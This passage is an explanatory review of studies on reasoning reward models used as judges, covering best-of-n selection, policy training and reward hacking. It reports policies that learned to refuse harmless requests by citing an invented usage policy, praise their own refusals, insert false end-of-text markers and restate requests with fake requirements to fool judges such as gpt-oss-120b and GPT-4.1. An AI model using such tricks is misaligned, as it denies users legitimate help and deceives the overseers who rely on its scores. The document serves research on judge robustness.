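| Majority vote over the eight answers | 86.8% | 0 |
| Qwen process reward model 7B | 87.8% | 8 |
| Qwen process reward model 72B | 88.5% | 8 |
| Reward Reasoning Model 7B, one analysis per comparison | 88.2% | 7 |
| Reward Reasoning Model 7B, eight analyses | 88.7% | 56 |
| Reward Reasoning Model 32B, one analysis | 90.0% | 7 |
| Reward Reasoning Model 32B, eight analyses | 90.4% | 56 |
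| A perfect choice | 91.7% | – |

For 4.9% of the problems, at least one of the eight solutions was correct but the vote did not select it. The 32-billion-parameter judge closed about two thirds of that gap with a single analysis per comparison. The 7-billion-parameter judge beat the much larger process reward model only when it analysed every comparison eight times, and then by 0.2 points.

A judge can beat majority voting because it can choose a minority answer. Suppose five of eight solutions give 12, two give 15 and one gives 18, and the correct answer is 15. The vote returns 12, and sampling more solutions won't help if 12 is the policy's most common answer. A judge that finds the error in the solutions giving 12 can still choose 15.

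The comparison is less favourable to the judge once computation is counted. The 32-billion-parameter judge does about 4.6 times as much computation per token as the policy. If an analysis is about as long as a solution, seven comparisons take as much computation as generating 32 more solutions, so a fair comparison is with a vote over about 40 solutions. With eight analyses per comparison, it is with a vote over about 264. *Reward Reasoning Model* gives no result for votes of that size. The smaller judge uses much less computation. Its seven comparisons take about as much as generating seven more solutions, and it scored 1.4 points higher than a vote over eight.

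*When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) examines how to divide a compute budget between writing solutions and checking them with a generative reward model. It finds that as the budget grows, the number of solutions should grow 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the number of checks per solution. If checking uses most of the compute, a budget 64 times larger should go toward 12 to 16 times as many solutions, with four to five times as many checks of each.

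These selection tests use maths and exam questions because an answer key makes it easy to tell whether the judge chose well. Majority voting also works on these questions, but it can't be used to choose among eight short stories. A judge could be useful for that kind of task even if it never beat voting in maths, but these tests don't measure that use.

### Checking every step

*Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) uses reasoning models that were not trained as judges. The researchers prompt a model to analyze a solution, then write 1 if it is correct or 0 if it is not. The score is the probability the model assigns to 1. They also split the solution into steps and have the model analyze each one separately. The final score is the average of the score for the whole solution and a combined score for the steps.

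The researchers combine the steps' scores by averaging their log-odds and converting the result back into a probability. If a judge gives three steps probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.05, the combined score is 0.89. The usual method would take the lowest score, 0.05. Averaging worked better in their experiments, even though one wrong step can ruin a proof. This may be because a judge that checks many steps is likely to wrongly flag one of them.

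The developers first tested step-by-step checking on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 maths solutions in which the judge has to find the first wrong step. The solutions average 7.56 steps, so analysing each step separately takes about as much compute as analysing the whole solution eight times. The scores are F1 scores, which penalise both missed errors and false alarms.

| Model | One analysis | Vote over eight analyses | One analysis per step | Vote over eight analyses per step |
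|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 7B | 54.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 73.7 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 32B | 75.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 82.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.5 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 82.0 |

With the same amount of compute, checking each step scored higher than checking the whole solution repeatedly, although the difference was only 0.8 points for the distilled 32-billion-parameter model. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen process reward model scored 78.3. The paper's headline margin of 4.5 points over that model comes from the last column, where each solution requires about 60 analyses.

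The researchers then used these evaluators for best-of-n with three policies, Eurus-2-SFT, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 7B, on seven benchmarks, including competition problems from AIME 2024. Reasoning evaluators choosing from eight solutions beat direct evaluators choosing from 64 by 4.3 to 6.6%. The researchers describe the two as having the same computing budget, which is plausible because eight solutions of seven or eight steps need about 70 analyses, while the direct evaluators needed 56 more solutions.

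A direct evaluator doesn't always do better with more answers to choose from, though. The Skywork model did worse on MBPP Plus as the number of answers grew, and comparing the reasoning evaluators with a direct evaluator that has the same weakness would make the reasoning evaluators look better than they are. In maths, a majority vote over the 64 solutions would be a harder test, and it would require only the solutions themselves.

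### Training policies on questions with answer keys

Several developers also used their judges to train policies, with the following designs.

| Judge and training method | Policy | Other judges in the comparison | What scored the final policy | Answers that the judge rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Reasoning Model 32B, GRPO | DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 7B | None | Answer keys | Fresh answers throughout training |
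| Libra-RM 32B, DPO | DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | Six reward models and prompted models | Answer keys | Four per question from the starting policy |
| Reward Reasoning Model 7B and 32B, DPO | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o | A language model | A fixed set |
| Think-RM 8B, GRPO | Llama 3.1 8B | A scalar model and two judges with short explanations | A language model | Fresh answers to 3,000 prompts |

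*Reward Reasoning Model* used GRPO to train a policy on questions from WebInstruct, a general question collection, with the reference answers withheld. The policy generated eight answers to each question and was rewarded according to their Elo ratings. Its accuracy on MMLU-Pro and GPQA rose steadily during training. Both benchmarks are scored against answer keys, so learning to produce answers the judge rates highly could not alone explain the improvement.

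The run had no comparison judge, so it doesn't show that reasoning caused the gain. The judge was also more than four times the size of the policy, and training could have transferred some of its knowledge to the policy. Even a much simpler reward might have helped, such as one point for matching the most common answer in the group. The test also cut answers off at 8,000 tokens, and models of this type often write long answers, so some of the gain could come from the policy learning to finish within the limit.

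Zhou and colleagues compared seven judges, including scalar models and reasoning models. The policy wrote four solutions to each problem from a public maths and code collection, and each judge marked the solutions correct or incorrect without seeing the reference answer. Zhou and colleagues then paired solutions marked correct with ones marked incorrect and trained the policy on the pairs with DPO.

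They tested the policies on the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025, averaging over 32 attempts at each problem. The maths version of Libra-RM gave the best results. The Qwen policy rose from 55.5% to 57.7% on the 2024 problems and from 39.2% to 43.3% on the 2025 problems, and the Llama policy rose from 30.7% to 35.4% on the 2025 problems. Each competition has 30 problems, so these gains equal 0.7 to 1.4 more problems solved per attempt at the whole set.

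Policies did better when their judge was more accurate on Libra Bench, which Zhou and colleagues built to test how well judges mark maths solutions. The reasoning models were more accurate than the other judges on this test and also trained better policies. This is evidence that a gain in label accuracy can carry over to training, but the judges and policies were tested on unusually similar material. Libra Bench consists of solutions to problems from MATH, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, and the policies were later tested on many of the same problems. The correlation might be weaker for a judge tested on one kind of problem and used on another.

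The errors that Zhou and colleagues report also help explain why accuracy matters so much for this kind of training. Half the solutions in Libra Bench are correct. When the maths version of Libra-RM called a solution correct, it was right 78% of the time, and when it called one incorrect, it was right 87% of the time. A training pair needs one solution that the model calls correct and one that it calls incorrect. If the errors are independent, 68% of pairs rank a correct solution above an incorrect one, and only 3% have the two reversed. In the remaining 29%, both solutions are correct or both are incorrect, so the pair gives no information about which answer is right.

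The same calculation for GPT-4.1, which was right 69% of the time in each case, gives 48% good pairs and 9% reversed ones. Libra-RM is only about 13 points more accurate, but it produces 24 good pairs for each reversed pair, against five for GPT-4.1. The errors are probably not independent, however. A judge that solves a problem wrongly will tend to reject correct solutions and accept those that share its mistake, which makes reversed pairs more common than estimated here.

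### Training policies on open-ended requests

*Reward Reasoning Model* also used three judges to label answers to 80,000 prompts from the Tülu 3 collection, and trained Qwen2.5 7B on each set of labels with DPO. It tested the resulting models on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers to difficult requests.

| Source of the labels | Arena-Hard score | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
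| No DPO training | 18.3 | 16.7–20.0 |
| GPT-4o | 51.9 | 48.9–54.8 |
| Reward Reasoning Model 7B | 53.8 | 52.1–55.7 |
| Reward Reasoning Model 32B | 55.4 | 52.8–58.1 |

All three judges raised the score by more than 33 points, and the best judge's gain was 3.5 points larger than GPT-4o's. The choice of judge therefore accounts for about a tenth of the largest gain, and the intervals for GPT-4o and the 32-billion-parameter judge overlap. The two reasoning judges also had an advantage, because they had already trained on preference pairs from the same Tülu collection. It is still impressive that a 7-billion-parameter judge's labels were at least as useful as GPT-4o's.

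Hong and colleagues' experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of long reasoning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 3,000 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and measured how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers on AlpacaEval2. GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, so the benchmark also reports a *length-controlled* win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if the answers being compared were equally long.

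| Judge that supplied the reward | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24.5% | 31.1% | 2,296 |
| Scalar model | 27.5% | 33.1% | 2,300 |
| Short explanations, learned from people | 31.9% | 40.3% | 2,430 |
| Short explanations, learned from QwQ-32B | 31.7% | 41.1% | 2,408 |
| Think-RM, names the better answer | 31.6% | 47.2% | 2,838 |
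| Think-RM, rates the strength of preference | 31.9% | 42.7% | 2,574 |

The four policies that learned from written judgements scored within 0.4 points of one another on the length-controlled measure, even though Think-RM had beaten the judges with short explanations by more than seven points on RM-Bench. A benchmark lead in maths helps little when the policy trains on ordinary conversations. Hong and colleagues point out that the judges were about equally accurate on HH-RLHF's own test pairs, at 65.0% for Think-RM and 64.4% for a judge with short explanations, probably because the prompts are easy.

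Long reasoning wasn't clearly worth the extra tokens in this setting either. The judges with short explanations generated four per comparison and took a vote. The judge that learned from people wrote about 100 tokens per explanation on the preference benchmarks, so four votes took around 400. Think-RM wrote more than 1,000 tokens on the same benchmarks.

The raw win rates are more favourable to Think-RM but harder to interpret. The policy with the highest raw win rate also wrote answers 24% longer than the original model's. Longer answers can be more helpful, so the extra length doesn't prove reward hacking. But if the training judge and GPT-4 both score longer answers higher, a policy can raise its score with both by writing more. Grading against an answer key avoids this shared error, so the maths and science results are easier to trust.

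Wang and colleagues give the least detail about policy training. The conference version of their GRAM-R² paper lists RLHF among the experiments but contains no RLHF results. In the extended version, they report that policies trained with GRAM-R² using PPO consistently beat those trained with other reward models on AlpacaEval2, which also uses a language model as the judge.

### Why success with a few samples says little about long training

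Best-of-n puts little pressure on a judge. The KL divergence between the selected answers and the policy's ordinary answers is at most

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which is 1.2 for eight answers, 2.5 for 32 and 3.2 for 64. Because the logarithm grows so slowly, reaching a divergence of 10 would take about 60,000 answers per prompt. Policy training has no such limit, since each update starts from the policy that the last one produced.

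Suppose a judge gives top marks to any answer containing a certain phrase, and the starting policy writes that phrase in one answer out of 10,000. With 32 answers per prompt, the phrase would appear for about 0.3% of prompts. It could affect about three questions on a 1,000-question test, so the judge would look sound.

In policy training, 128 prompts with eight answers each give 1,024 answers per step, so the phrase appears about once every ten steps. Each time, the answer containing it can get an advantage of up to +2.65, and the phrase becomes a little more common. If its frequency doubles every 50 steps, it is in only four of every 10,000 answers after 100 steps, and a developer who stopped there would report a successful run. By about step 650, it is in nearly all answers.

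The binary version of Think-RM rated about 12,000 answers in its policy run, over roughly six rounds of sampling. A flaw that rare would have appeared about once. Liu, Yu and colleagues' runs involved more than a million answers. The DPO experiments put even less pressure on the judge, because it labelled the answers once, before training. A policy can still pick up the judge's biases from those labels, but it can't try new answers and learn from the judge's ratings of them.

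Failing a test this small is more informative than passing it. The Skywork model's choices got worse with 30 answers or fewer. Even this weak selection was enough to expose its errors, which is good evidence that a policy could exploit them. The reasoning judges passed the same kind of test, which rules out flaws that are common in ordinary answers but not rare flaws that only a long training run would amplify.

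## Do reasoning judges prevent reward hacking?

In a March 2026 study, Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale did long training runs with direct and reasoning judges. By the gold judge's scores, policies trained with direct judges eventually got worse, while those trained with the larger reasoning judges kept improving. But when the team read answers from the highest-scoring policy, they found that it refused ordinary requests and had learned to get the gold judge to rate its refusals as correct. The reasoning judge had not prevented reward hacking in this policy, and the gold judge had not detected it.

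### How the experiment worked

The gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from the Tülu 3 preference collection on a scale from 0 to 9, and Liu and colleagues used its output to train Qwen3 models as judges. The direct judges, with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, learned only to predict the gold judge's score. The reasoning judges, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate its written analyses and then underwent reinforcement learning. The two groups therefore differed both in whether they reasoned and in whether they had seen how the gold judge arrived at its scores.

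The judges then supplied the reward for three policies, which started from the chat models Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. All three answer without reasoning first. In each GRPO step, a policy wrote eight answers to each of 128 prompts, and training ran for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge was used only for evaluation, scoring each policy's answers to a set of test prompts at different points in training.

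Liu and colleagues also tried to make the judge difficult to manipulate, because policies in preliminary experiments had learned to write text aimed at it. They put markers around the answer in the judge's prompt and told the judge to treat everything between the markers as part of the answer. They also told it to rate an answer as very poor if it seemed designed to win a high score.

The trained judges looked similar on a fixed test set. Agreement with the gold judge (Krippendorff's alpha times 100) was 89.3 for the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge, 87.8 for the 14-billion-parameter direct judge and 85.9 for the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. A developer choosing between the last two on this evidence would have picked the direct judge.

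### Larger direct judges delayed the problem

Most policies trained with direct judges reached the maximum score of 9 from their training judge. All of them showed severe reward hacking under the gold judge by the end of training. Policies trained with larger direct judges generally reached a higher peak and began to decline later, which fits what Gao and colleagues found with scalar models.

A developer would need the gold judge to know when to stop training, because the training judge's score keeps rising after the gold judge's score peaks. But a developer with an affordable and reliable gold judge would have little need for a training judge.

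Liu and colleagues also tried a KL penalty at four strengths, from 0.001 to 0.1, with the 14-billion-parameter direct judge and the Llama policy, but the policy hacked the reward at every strength.

Maths problems have known answers, so they can be used to check this pattern without a gold judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used GRPO to train small Qwen2.5 policies on grade-school problems. The rewards came from direct judges that had not been trained to judge and did not see the reference answers. The table shows the results for the policy with 0.5 billion parameters. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct solutions at the start.

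| Judge | Wrong solutions accepted before training | Wrong solutions accepted in steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 43% | 99% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 27% | 89% |

In each model family, the policy fooled the larger judge less often. Family mattered about as much as size, since the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 47% of wrong solutions while the OLMo judge of the same size accepted 89%. Most of the wrong solutions were fluent but had a mistake in the setup or the arithmetic. One was correct until the last step, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31.

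The policies also gained little real skill. With each of five judges, the larger policy, which has 1.5 billion parameters, improved its accuracy on new problems by at most 3.7 points on average, about the size of the sampling error. When Wang rewarded the same policy according to the answer key instead, accuracy rose by 5.4 points. The smaller policy didn't clearly improve even with the answer key, so its lack of progress can't be attributed to the judges.

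### Gold scores rose late with reasoning judges

Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges also earned nearly the highest possible scores from those judges. But their scores from the gold judge rose too, and were still rising late in training.

Gold scores improved fairly slowly until somewhere between step 700 and step 1,000, then climbed much faster. This timing was odd because ordinary learning usually brings the largest gains early. Liu and colleagues took the late acceleration as a sign that the policies had discovered an effective way to earn high scores after enough exploration.

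By step 700, a policy had written about 717,000 graded answers, so a run as short as Think-RM's would probably have ended too early to show what these policies learned.

Another project produced a similar jump by accident. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a Qwen3 4B policy trained with GRPO on questions from HotpotQA, with GPT-4o as the judge. Around step 400, its judged accuracy on SimpleQA, a separate set of factual questions, jumped from about 5% to about 95%. Only 6.7% of the answers marked correct contained the reference answer, so the policy's real accuracy was still close to its starting level. The policy had learned a formatting style that GPT-4o rewarded. Three other models and every other mix of rewards in the same project behaved normally.

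Reasoning didn't prevent reward hacking with the smallest judge, which has 1.7 billion parameters. Policies trained with the reasoning judge of that size peaked higher and then declined less steeply than those trained with the direct judge, but they still declined.

Reasoning didn't help much either without training on the gold judge's output. When Liu and colleagues used an unmodified Qwen3 4B as a reasoning judge, its scores for the policies soon rose, but the gold judge's scores showed only limited improvement. The strong results therefore came from what the 4- and 8-billion-parameter judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b.

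### What the highest-scoring policy had learned

Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found the same strategy throughout. The model refused harmless requests, such as one for an essay on personal habits, by citing a usage policy that did not exist. Its answers then presented the invented rule as genuine and praised the refusal.

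In its written analysis of the essay answer, the gold judge accepted the invented rule, reasoned that a prohibited request should be refused, found nothing manipulative in the answer, and gave it a 9. Each step follows from the one before, but accepting the rule was a mistake because it came from the answer the judge was supposed to evaluate. Longer reasoning would help here only if it led the judge to check where the rule came from.

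This failure undermines the experiment's main assumption, that the gold judge's scores are correct. Those scores showed great improvement even though the policy had become useless for the requests it refused. The policy could not search directly for the gold judge's weaknesses, because that judge never supplied a reward during policy training. But the answers it learned to give to get undeserved high scores from the training judge also got them from the gold judge.

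Liu and colleagues revised the gold judge's prompt to help it detect the manipulation. They changed the prompt's format, content and structure, described the manipulation specifically, and put rules against it in the system instructions. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, still failed to detect the manipulation, even though OpenAI had trained the model to follow system instructions over anything in the text it is judging.

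It is less clear what the two Qwen policies learned. Their scores from the gold judge also rose, and Liu and colleagues attribute the success of reasoning-trained policies in general to adversarial answers. However, their detailed account covers the Llama policy, and they did no systematic human evaluation, so some of the Qwen policies' improvement may be real.

### The same answers fooled a public benchmark

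To see whether the strategy worked beyond gpt-oss-120b, Liu and colleagues tested the Llama policy on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark with 250 creative writing requests and 500 hard prompts, which include software and maths problems. GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, which is Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing and o3-mini for hard prompts. A score of 50% means that the policy is level with the baseline. The judge, the requests and the way of judging all differed from those used in training.

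Liu and colleagues tested a second Llama policy, which they had trained on win rates from an 8-billion-parameter pairwise judge. The scores below include the benchmark's correction for style.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with the pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with the pointwise reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
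| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B | 36.4% | 8.2% |

These scores are hard to believe even without reading the answers. Nemotron, also based on Llama 3.1, has almost nine times as many parameters as either policy but scored less than half as high on creative writing. GPT-4.1, the judge, also rated the pairwise-trained policy's answers well above its own on both parts of the benchmark.

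The pairwise-trained policy used a somewhat different strategy. It put false end-of-text signals in its answers, repeatedly praised their quality, and restated the user's request with extra requirements that it then met. GPT-4.1 tended to mistake those requirements for the user's own and mark down the competing answer for ignoring them.

The style correction did not remove the effect. Without the correction, the pairwise-trained policy scored 99.2% on creative writing and 97.2% on hard prompts, above o3 on both. With it, the policy came second to o3 on both. Style correction adjusts for surface features such as length and formatting, but the manipulation depended on what the answers claimed.

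The effect was strongest for Llama. Policies trained from Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B did not reach the same level on Arena-Hard, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models. Similarly, only one of several models in *When the Judge Gets Played* learned the trick. Whether a policy finds an exploit depends partly on luck, so one run without reward hacking is weak evidence that a judge can't be exploited.

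### Why did the reasoning judges behave differently?

Liu and colleagues changed several parts of their recipe to find out which ones mattered. In the most informative test, they trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, using the gold judge's scores but not its analyses. These judges still reasoned before every score. Policies trained with them nevertheless hacked the reward much as policies trained with direct judges had, earning high scores from the training judge and poor ones from the gold judge.

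So writing an analysis before the verdict was not enough to prevent reward hacking. In creative writing, too, Raychev and colleagues usually got worse policies from reasoning judges trained by reinforcement learning than from direct judges. However, this result relies on the ratings of one gold judge built from the same model family.

In another test, the gold judge wrote a rubric, or list of criteria, for each prompt. A 14-billion-parameter direct judge received these rubrics both during its own training and while it supplied rewards. They raised its agreement with the gold judge from 41.7 to 60.9 before training and from 87.8 to 89.7 after training, slightly above the best reasoning judge. Policies trained with this direct judge still hacked the reward. The gold judge wrote each rubric without seeing any answers, so the rubric could not point out suspicious passages in them.

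Policies also did better when their judges reasoned at greater length. Among the 8-billion-parameter judges trained on analyses of different lengths, the one with the shortest analyses, about 43 tokens, gave its policies high rewards sooner, and those policies hacked the reward more severely. Policies trained with a judge that used about 200 tokens per analysis did better under the gold judge, especially the policy built from Qwen2.5. Those trained with a judge that used about 982 tokens did best on average.

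To make this comparison fairer, Liu and colleagues kept only the examples where the shorter analysis reached the same verdict as the long one. That left 125,000 examples for the shortest analyses, against about 165,000 for the other two lengths. The judge with the least reasoning therefore had the least data, and probably fewer difficult cases. This may partly explain its poor result.

The table lists these pointwise judges in order of agreement with the gold judge.

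| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies' scores from the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 8B reasoning, about 43 tokens | 79.9 | More severe reward hacking than with 200 tokens |
| 4B reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 4B reasoning, full recipe | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B reasoning, about 200 tokens | 86.0 | Between the results for 43 and 982 tokens |
| 8B reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
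| 14B direct | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 8B reasoning, about 982 tokens (full recipe) | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 14B direct with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |

Judges' agreement scores on fixed answers did not predict which judges' policies kept improving. The two 4-billion-parameter judges have the same base model, both reason before scoring, and differ by less than one point in agreement, yet they produced opposite results in training. The judge with the highest agreement led to reward hacking. The fixed answers presumably contained few attempts at manipulation, so how a judge handled them would hardly affect its agreement score.

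The pairwise judges are a partial exception, because the policy trained with the more accurate judge was also the one whose scores from the gold judge kept rising. After training, the reasoning judge matched the gold judge's choice on 94.8% of pairs and the direct judge did so on 90.0%, so the reasoning judge made about half as many mistakes.

Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning is essential, and that supervising a judge's reasoning may matter more than checking its verdicts. Their results fit that conclusion, but the gold judge was itself deceived, so it is unclear what the training judges learned from its analyses.

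The reasoning judges may have learned the gold judge's blind spots. A policy exploits whatever weaknesses its training judge has. The gold judge's scores fall and the hacking is visible unless the gold judge shares those weaknesses, in which case both judges' scores rise together. A judge that imitates the gold judge's analyses may learn to accept the same false premises, which would make it more likely that both scores rise.

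Another possibility is that these judges were harder to exploit. They may have rejected the crude tricks that worked on direct judges, so that only manipulation good enough to mislead strong models still earned a high reward. The Arena-Hard results give this explanation some support, since GPT-4.1 also rated the manipulative answers highly, even though no training judge had been trained on its analyses.

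Researchers could help tell these explanations apart by giving the Llama policy's deceptive answers to the judges trained by reinforcement learning alone. If those judges rejected the answers, the weakness probably came from the gold judge's analyses. If they accepted them, it is probably common to many models. Liu and colleagues don't report such a test, and they used only one gold judge, so they couldn't see whether a different one would have passed on different weaknesses.

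The successful method requires an evaluator that can write out its reasoning for a large number of examples. A language model can supply 164,000 analyses for a judge to imitate. Most human preference data record only which answer people preferred, so a judge trained on them is more like the judges that learned from scores alone.

### Would more judges help?

Liu and colleagues warn against relying on a single judge or a single benchmark. They suggest training judges on adversarial answers, updating prompts and rubrics as policies change, and combining several judges. Combining judges works best when they make different mistakes, because a policy then has to find an answer that fools them all.

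*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that judges from different families are different enough. Zhou trained Qwen3 policies on grade-school maths using their own judgements as the reward, without access to the correct answers and with reasoning suppressed. The judged pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at 20%. The final gap of 74 points is close to the maximum of 80 possible at that accuracy.

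Judges from the Llama and Gemma families also accepted the policies' errors, and a strict ensemble of judges from three families still accepted 55% of these errors. Training against the ensemble did not solve the problem, nor did using stronger judges or prompting the judge to recompute the answer. These policies had learned to write plausible mistakes, which is a different kind of hacking from the invented rules in Liu and colleagues' study. In both cases, though, a policy trained against one judge produced answers that other models also accepted.

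Making the judge commit to its own answer before considering the policy's did work in Zhou's experiments. The judge then accepted no wrong answers during training. This defence suits maths, where the judge can compare two final answers, but it is harder to apply to essays, because two good essays can have little in common. The Arena-Hard instructions for hard prompts include a weaker version, in which GPT-4.1 has to write its own answer before it judges the two it is given. The pairwise-trained Llama policy still scored 86.2%.

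## Why did a second study favour judges that do not reason?

In October 2026, Raychev and colleagues reported almost the opposite of what Liu and colleagues had found in March. Raychev's reasoning judges were more accurate than the direct judges at every size, yet in seven of eight comparisons the gold judge rated the policy trained with the direct judge higher. The studies conflict less than they appear to, because the two teams trained their reasoning judges differently. When both teams trained them only on the gold judge's verdicts, reasoning did not protect policies in either study.

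### How the experiment worked

The task was to write a short story in response to a prompt from the Reddit forum that LitBench draws on. Raychev and colleagues used a Qwen3-32B model that writes no analyses as their gold judge. They trained it on votes for 21,000 pairs of stories, then used it to label about 21,800 more pairs. Each size of training judge had a direct version, which learned to imitate the gold judge's verdicts, and a reasoning version, which was trained with GRPO to reach the same verdicts.

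The policies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, with reasoning mode switched off. At each step of online DPO, the policy wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts, and the judge picked a winner. A run lasted about 460 steps, so a policy wrote roughly 177,000 stories. Every ten steps the researchers saved a snapshot, a set of stories for a fixed list of prompts.

The gold judge compared stories from different snapshots, and an Elo fit converted its verdicts into ratings. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 200 to winning 76%. Ratings are comparable only within one set of competitors. For example, the 4-billion-parameter policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter direct judge peaked at 1,488 in the main set and at 961 in a smaller one.

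### Direct judges trained the higher-rated policies

The table shows how far the direct judge's policy led the reasoning judge's policy in each setting. A negative number means the reasoning judge's policy was ahead.

| Policy | Judge | Lead at peak | 95% interval | Lead over each run's five best snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 | −19 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 | +94 |
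| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 | +24 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 | +159 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 | +141 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 | +25 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 | +193 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 | +243 |

The average lead at peak is 126 points, which corresponds to winning 67% of comparisons. Five of the eight intervals exclude zero.

Those intervals are too narrow. They come from resampling the gold judge's verdicts, so they reflect how much the ratings depend on which comparisons it happened to make. Each setting had only one training run, and how much a second run would differ is unknown. The settings also overlap, since four of the eight use a 4-billion-parameter judge. One unusually poor reasoning judge of that size could therefore account for half of the results in the table.

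Ratings of single snapshots are also noisy. In a related comparison, one policy's rating rose from 414 to 542 in ten steps while another's fell from 577 to 501. These changes are comparable to the average gap between the two kinds of judge. A peak is the highest of about 47 such ratings. The average of the five best snapshots is steadier, and it gives the same seven-to-one result, with a mean lead of 107 points.

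Policies also lost fewer rating points under direct judges, falling an average of 60 from their peak to the end of the run, compared with 130 under reasoning judges. Some of each loss is noise, because a run's last rating is nearly always lower than its best, but that should affect both groups about equally.

With 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges, larger policies peaked sooner. The two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, the 4-billion-parameter policy at around step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy at around step 130. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses faster. The 4-billion-parameter policy showed the usual signs of reward hacking. Between steps 320 and 460, its rating from the reasoning judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from the gold judge fell from 803 to 501.

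The same study includes a comparison that varies reasoning and little else. The researchers trained 4-billion-parameter policies with Qwen3 4B as it came, before any training as a judge, once in each mode:

| 4B judge | Peak rating before judge training | Peak rating after judge training |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 476 | 961 |
| Reasoning | 542 | 803 |

Before judge training, the reasoning judge's policy scored 66 points higher than the direct judge's, a lead within the noise. Judge training then improved the direct judge's policy by 485 points and the reasoning judge's by only 261. The reversal still suggests that the problem lies in how the reasoning judges were trained, and that writing an analysis did no harm by itself.

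### A more accurate judge can be a worse teacher

Raychev and colleagues also saved their 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge every 50 steps of its own training and used the saved versions to train policies.

| Judge training steps | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the gold judge | 59.7% | 61.5% | 64.5% | 68.7% | 71.5% | 79.2% | 82.3% |

The judge from step 250 trained a better policy than the judge from step 300, although it was 3.1 points less accurate. Developers usually keep the version with the best validation score, as Liu and colleagues did, but here they would have chosen the judge that trained the worse policy.

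This is a single comparison, from policy runs less than half as long as the main ones, and the published graph shows smoothed curves without ratings for each judge. It doesn't show that accuracy is unimportant, since the trained reasoning judge was about 23 points more accurate than the untrained one and its policy peaked 261 points higher. But the last few points of accuracy may not help, so a developer could try more than one version of a judge in short policy runs before choosing.

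The DPO loss shows why a small gain in accuracy guarantees nothing. For a pair of stories, let $\Delta$ be how much more the policy favours the gold judge's choice than the reference model does, measured in log-probability. If the training judge agrees with the gold judge, the loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$. If it disagrees, the loss is $-\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. The gradients of the two differ by

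$$\nabla \ell_{\text{wrong}} - \nabla \ell_{\text{right}} = \beta\,\nabla\Delta .$$

So the damage from a wrong verdict depends on $\nabla\Delta$, the direction in which that pair moves the policy. If a judge is wrong on a random 17% of pairs, the average update at the start of training still has the same direction as the gold judge's, with about two thirds of the magnitude. But errors that all favour the same feature add up. Raychev and colleagues offer the identity only as a possible explanation, because they did not keep the data needed to measure the effect of individual errors.

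### Larger judges helped, even when they were larger than the policy

With a 4-billion-parameter policy, larger direct judges gave steadily better results. The average rating of the five best snapshots was 1,467 with the 4-billion-parameter judge, 1,513 with the 8-billion one and 1,630 with the 14-billion one. The gain from the smallest judge to the largest corresponds to winning 72% of comparisons. Results with reasoning judges were less consistent, with average ratings of 1,488 at 8 billion parameters and 1,437 at 14 billion.

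A fit to all 16 runs puts numbers on both kinds of scaling:

| Judge | Gain from doubling the judge | Gain from doubling the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 136 points | 176 points |
| Reasoning | 116 points | 119 points |

The fit has six coefficients for 16 data points, so it describes these runs but is a poor basis for predicting others. Part of the gain from a larger policy also arises because larger models write better stories to begin with.

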